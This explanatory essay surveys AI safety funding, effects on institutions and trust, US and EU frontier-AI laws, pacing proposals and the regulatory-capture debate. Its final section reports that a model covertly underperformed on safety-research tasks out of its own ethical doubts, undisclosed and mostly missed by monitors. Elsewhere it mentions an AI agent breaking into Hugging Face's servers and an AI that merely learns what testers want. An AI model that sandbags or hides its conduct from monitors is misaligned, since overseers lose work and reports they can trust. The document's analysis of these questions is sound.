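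These cases show that chatbots can help produce a flood of text that people struggle to filter, but not that such a flood has changed a regulation or reduced public trust in regulators. Some of the extra text is also welcome. A tenant who writes badly in English may finally be able to send a clear complaint, and a filter that rejects everything written with a chatbot's help would reject that complaint too.

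### Damage by design

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that better filters or more testing, which might deal with some of these problems, would not be enough, because AI weakens institutions when it works as intended. The two law professors call current systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the press.

One argument is that AI weakens institutions, meaning the shared norms and roles that make sense of an activity (journalism, for example) rather than the organisations that carry it out (such as a newspaper). On this view, people learn a profession by doing its difficult tasks, so handing those tasks to AI leaves fewer people with the skill to judge the results. Automating a decision that used to pass through several people also removes their chances to object. Finally, institutions depend on colleagues who argue,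 compromise and come to share a purpose, and AI lets them work alone.

If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the usual complaint about safety spending overlooks the main problem. Even if a company doubled its safety budget and removed every fabricated citation, a junior lawyer who relied on its AI might never learn to read a case. Hartzog and Silbey leave room for rules that limit the spread of AI, but they doubt that safeguards within organisations will hold, because people under pressure to save money or time will water them down.

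Hartzog and Silbey's article is a theoretical argument. It doesn't compare institutions that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, and its conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. According to Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they compare AI with ideal institutions, when real ones are often slow, unfair or inaccessible.

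Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, thinks that comparisons with today's institutions somewhat miss the point, because the value of Hartzog and Silbey's article lies in its attention to norms and roles. But he points out that these norms and roles were decaying before generative AI. He cites the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave way. Horwitz suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun.

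### Cause or coincidence

Broad American figures so far don't show the faster fall in trust that would be expected if AI were accelerating the decline. Gallup's average for confidence in major institutions fell from 33% in 2021 to 27% in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and was 28% in 2025. Trust in the mass media fell from 34% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, but it had fallen slightly faster between 2018 and 2022, from 45% to 34%.

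AI fakes also disrupted the 2024 elections less than many people expected. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Fakes have improved since, so this is weaker evidence about later elections.

A flat national average can't clear AI completely. Trust might have recovered from its 2022 low without it, and an average can hide a fall in the few places that use AI most. To find out, researchers could use the fact that organisations adopt AI at different times. Suppose that trust in the police falls from 60% to 54% in towns whose officers start using AI to write reports, and from 58% to 55% in similar towns whose officers don't. Everything that affected both groups, such as a national scandal, should account for three points of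 the fall. The other three would be the estimated effect of AI:

$$(54-60)-(55-58)=-3$$

This comparison works only if trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the software. It might not have, because police forces that are short of staff and already losing public confidence may be especially keen to buy it. Researchers can check whether trust followed parallel trends in the years before the purchase. They would also need large surveys. Surveying 1,000 people in each group before and after would give a margin of error on the estimated effect of about six points either way, twice the size of the effect itself. Reducing it to three points would require around 4,000 people in each group each time.

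If residents don't know that their police use AI, their trust could hold up even as police reports get worse. A good study would therefore measure errors in the reports as well as trust. To attribute any fall in trust to missing safety work, it would also have to include some towns where the software had gone through that work before the police bought it.

### Campaign money and a lawsuit

Concern about AI has reached elections. AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates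 who favour stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own political groups to spend on state races.

Those sums, which predate the campaign's most expensive months, show that the companies care about regulation. They are a poor guide to what voters care about, because political groups advertise on whatever subject they think will work. A group tied to Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress, over his past work for the data company Palantir. Presumably it did not expect voters to turn against him for wanting to regulate AI.

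Neither party had gained much from the public's unease about AI. In AP-NORC's poll six weeks before the vote, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. 31% approved of how President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, was handling AI. The poll doesn't show how many people would change their vote over AI, and someone can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate based on taxes or abortion.

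On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI.

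California's main law against unfair business practices allows a judge to order a company to stop an unfair practice. A private plaintiff must normally have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice. The executives' warnings may help show that the companies knew of the danger. They don't settle whether going ahead is unfair, since the same executives argue that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Most Americans told CBS News they wanted to slow AI down, and the nonprofits are asking for more than that.

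## Proposals to bring safety work closer to the pace of release

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a court to stop the most advanced AI models. Most other proposals would let companies continue, but make them spend more on safety, test models before launch or develop new ones more slowly. Several would lower the risk of catastrophe but do little about chatbots' effects on opinion, newsrooms or courts.

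### A minimum share for safety

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If that week was typical and computing roughly reflects the whole budget, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

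For every 100 chips it uses for research, Anthropic could move 27 to safety, which would cut its other research by 29%. It could instead add 41 chips for safety and leave its other research unchanged. It could also take existing work that uses 27 chips, such as training chatbots to make fewer factual errors, and relabel it as safety research without changing the work itself.

Relabelling other work as safety research is by far the cheapest option, and a regulator would struggle to catch it because an auditor can count chips but would have to judge what each experiment was for. Anthropic's 6% figure is based on best-effort labels, and the company says in its share-offering document that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

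In 2023, OpenAI pledged one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It reportedly never kept the pledge. The fixed amount made the pledge harder to fudge, but no outsider could inspect the accounts or impose a penalty. The pledge would also have shrunk relative to OpenAI's total computing power. If that total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 2.5% of the 2026 total.

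### Who gives up the computing

A company that gives safety research more computing has to take it from other work. Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its computing in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. In the model, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of the AI if the company changes nothing.

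Safety research builds up knowledge, $S$, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by $e^{-S}$. The monthly growth of $S$ depends on safety's share of computing, $s$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

At the usual 5% share, the bracket equals 1 and accumulated knowledge halves the danger about every eight months. Nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36%, because half of this learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

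Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about two months of service. The table shows what could be achieved within that limit if all the extra computing were diverted from serving customers, so that AI advanced as fast as before.

| Plan | Safety's share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
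| Same higher share throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| High share early, then back to normal | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve steps | Over a third, falling to 5% | Under a sixth, rising to 45% | 51% |

Early safety work protects the whole period that follows. Customers also lose little from it, because the company's computing doubles every six months and a third of it is a much smaller amount at the start. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14%. As with the larger risk, the plan removes just under half of the danger that would have accumulated.

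These results depend on untested judgements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, which in effect assumes that safety research works well. Gan also assumed that lessons from today's AI apply fully to much stronger AI, that rivals don't react, and that the danger ends after 18 months. When Gan let the danger continue, a fixed plan with the same cost to customers left the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

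It also isn't clear that customers should bear the burden. In the baseline they should, as long as they can use all the chips freed when capabilities research ends, because slower research would make them wait for those chips. The answer reverses once research takes more than 64% of computing. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share could be under 64%. But on those accounts Gan favours slowing capabilities research, the opposite of what the headline result seems to support.

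SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of computing that the largest developers can use for frontier research and development starting in April 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of the groups behind it. A company could comply by shifting computing to customer use, so the cap might slow research on stronger models without increasing safety research.

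### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. New York's is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Main duties | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report at launch | Similar to California's |
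| Reporting of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before a launch. Only the European fines are likely to worry a large company. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

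The laws also differ in what they count as an incident. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. California's definition depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and an AI agent can break into another company's servers without causing any of these.

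Existing rules barely cover AI's influence on public opinion. California's law covers catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and New York's is similar. The EU bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and its voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks for developers to assess. Google added manipulation to its safety framework about two months after the code appeared, so the code may already have led to some testing. But the ban and the code probably do not cover a chatbot that slightly slants its ordinary answers.

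In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent tests of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development. These tests, too, would not measure whether a chatbot changes how people vote.

Mandatory tests also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which a federal body, CAISI, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five companies each released a model every month and a team needed three weeks per model, testing all 60 models a year would take four teams. With two teams, about 25 models a year would launch without a finished test, which the framework would allow.

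### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver, and opponents can attack things that nobody wants.

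Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since been more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines a law built on risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, gives some of the details:

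- Companies would assess a model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Evaluators would have access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A government agency could stop a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

Inspecting models before launch would address the risk that they cause harm before they go on sale, as the model that broke into Hugging Face did. Parekh describes the power to stop training as close to a licence to train. That power would also require an agency to make a very difficult judgement, often on evidence that only the company has.

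The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. The wait would give researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. A company could still release the model to hundreds of millions of people on the first day, but later models would take longer to arrive.

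Amodei rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has large benefits and that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause research at once and use the time to negotiate with China. This is partly a factual dispute about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Amodei's plan might be enough if that takes a year or two, but a 90-day wait between models would be far too short if it takes ten.

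American rules that slow domestic AI development might slow China too. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead than it might seem, although the rules wouldn't stop China from catching up.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that companies could adopt themselves until researchers are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its general training. But loss is easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary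 text badly, so it would look weaker than it was.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss also does not measure anything a model learns in later training. This is a serious gap when the concern is influence on opinion. The update that made GPT-4o much more persuasive in March 2025 apparently changed only its post-training, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

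### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that big labs could absorb the plan's "fixed costs" but start-ups and businesses with small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Sacks had told CBS News in September that safety was up to the developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

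Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A hypothetical bill of $20 million would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million a year, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's June proposal would exempt that start-up, because it covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay about 4% of that revenue, so the proposal would still favour Anthropic over fairly large rivals.

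Sacks has a stronger case against a threshold based on computing alone. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ calculations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As chips get cheaper, more small companies will cross it. In October Sacks acknowledged that some ideas in a bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Congress could settle the part of the dispute about where to draw the line by keeping the revenue condition and raising the computing threshold over time. Lawfare reported that some start-ups say existing exemptions of this kind don't spare them the costs, so start-ups may remain unconvinced.

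The blogger Scott Alexander answered this sort of charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a few weeks before Amodei's second essay. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry.

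This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but Sacks's argument doesn't depend on his being insincere, because a rule can shut out competitors even if its author believes in it. The researchers in the survey answered questions about AI's dangers, and someone can agree that the danger is real but think Anthropic's bill is a poor response to it.

Critics who want stricter rules share Sacks's suspicion of the companies, although Sacks wants the opposite. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself. In September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which their own staff, independent auditors and a board committee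 would check their controls. The accord sets no minimum for safety research. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Independent research

AI companies do a growing share of safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of chips. Today most academics depend on the companies for access to the best models, and a company is unlikely to give its critics the best access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments and industry should ensure that independent evaluators have funding and sufficient access.

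The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill would have raised about $99 million in the third quarter of 2026. Companies could meet a spending quota by relabelling other work as safety research, but a levy is much harder to avoid this way because the money leaves the company. A public body could also use the money for work that companies neglect, such as research on courts or elections. However, it might choose its projects badly, and companies could move some of their data centres abroad.

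Studies of public opinion are limited more by access to AI products than by money. A trial with 38,000 people, enough to detect very small shifts, would cost $380,000 in payments at $10 each. But outsiders can't make ChatGPT give different answers to a random half of its users, so Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot.

Meta let academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, including the study that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta chose whether to allow it and Meta staff handled the data. A law could remove the need for permission. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines, including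 for research on elections. That should help them study ranked feeds and AI summaries, though it is less clear how far the right applies to chatbots. Access to data is also weaker than a right to run randomised experiments.

### What more money can't buy

Some people doubt that more money would help much, because the field may lack people who can do good safety research. If funding doubled while the number of qualified researchers rose by only 20%, each would have 67% more money, but they would not produce much more research. This is a reason to expect slow results from a sudden quota, but it is less convincing over several years. The rapid growth in safety papers since 2019 came mostly from outside the specialist safety organisations, so researchers do move into the field. Experienced supervisors may take longer to train.

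A funder also can't easily tell which research works. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that even if researchers reduced the risk of AI with dangerous goals, it could be hard to know that they had. An AI that behaves well in tests may be safe, or may have learned what the testers want to see. Research on many of the harms to public opinion and institutions is much easier to check. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, and an experiment can show whether a search summary changes people's views, so extra money for that work would be comparatively easy to spend well.

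Some safety research also speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. In Gan's model, a regulator who sets fixed shares without knowing whether safety work has this side effect can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. The regulator could remove that extra risk by learning whether the side effect exists, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce the worst case. A funder could therefore favour work that companies would not do on their own, such as measuring persuasion, over work that also improves the product.

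Money may buy less safety research as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. If output rose in proportion to computing, a company would need about 1.6 times as much computing to complete as much safety work as capabilities work.

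An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the gap is not inherent to language models. The later model's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which look harmful out of context, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly missed the problem, and it did not find the exact cause. A company that gave such a model a third of its research computing for safety work could meet a safety quota while getting much less safety research than that computing should produce.
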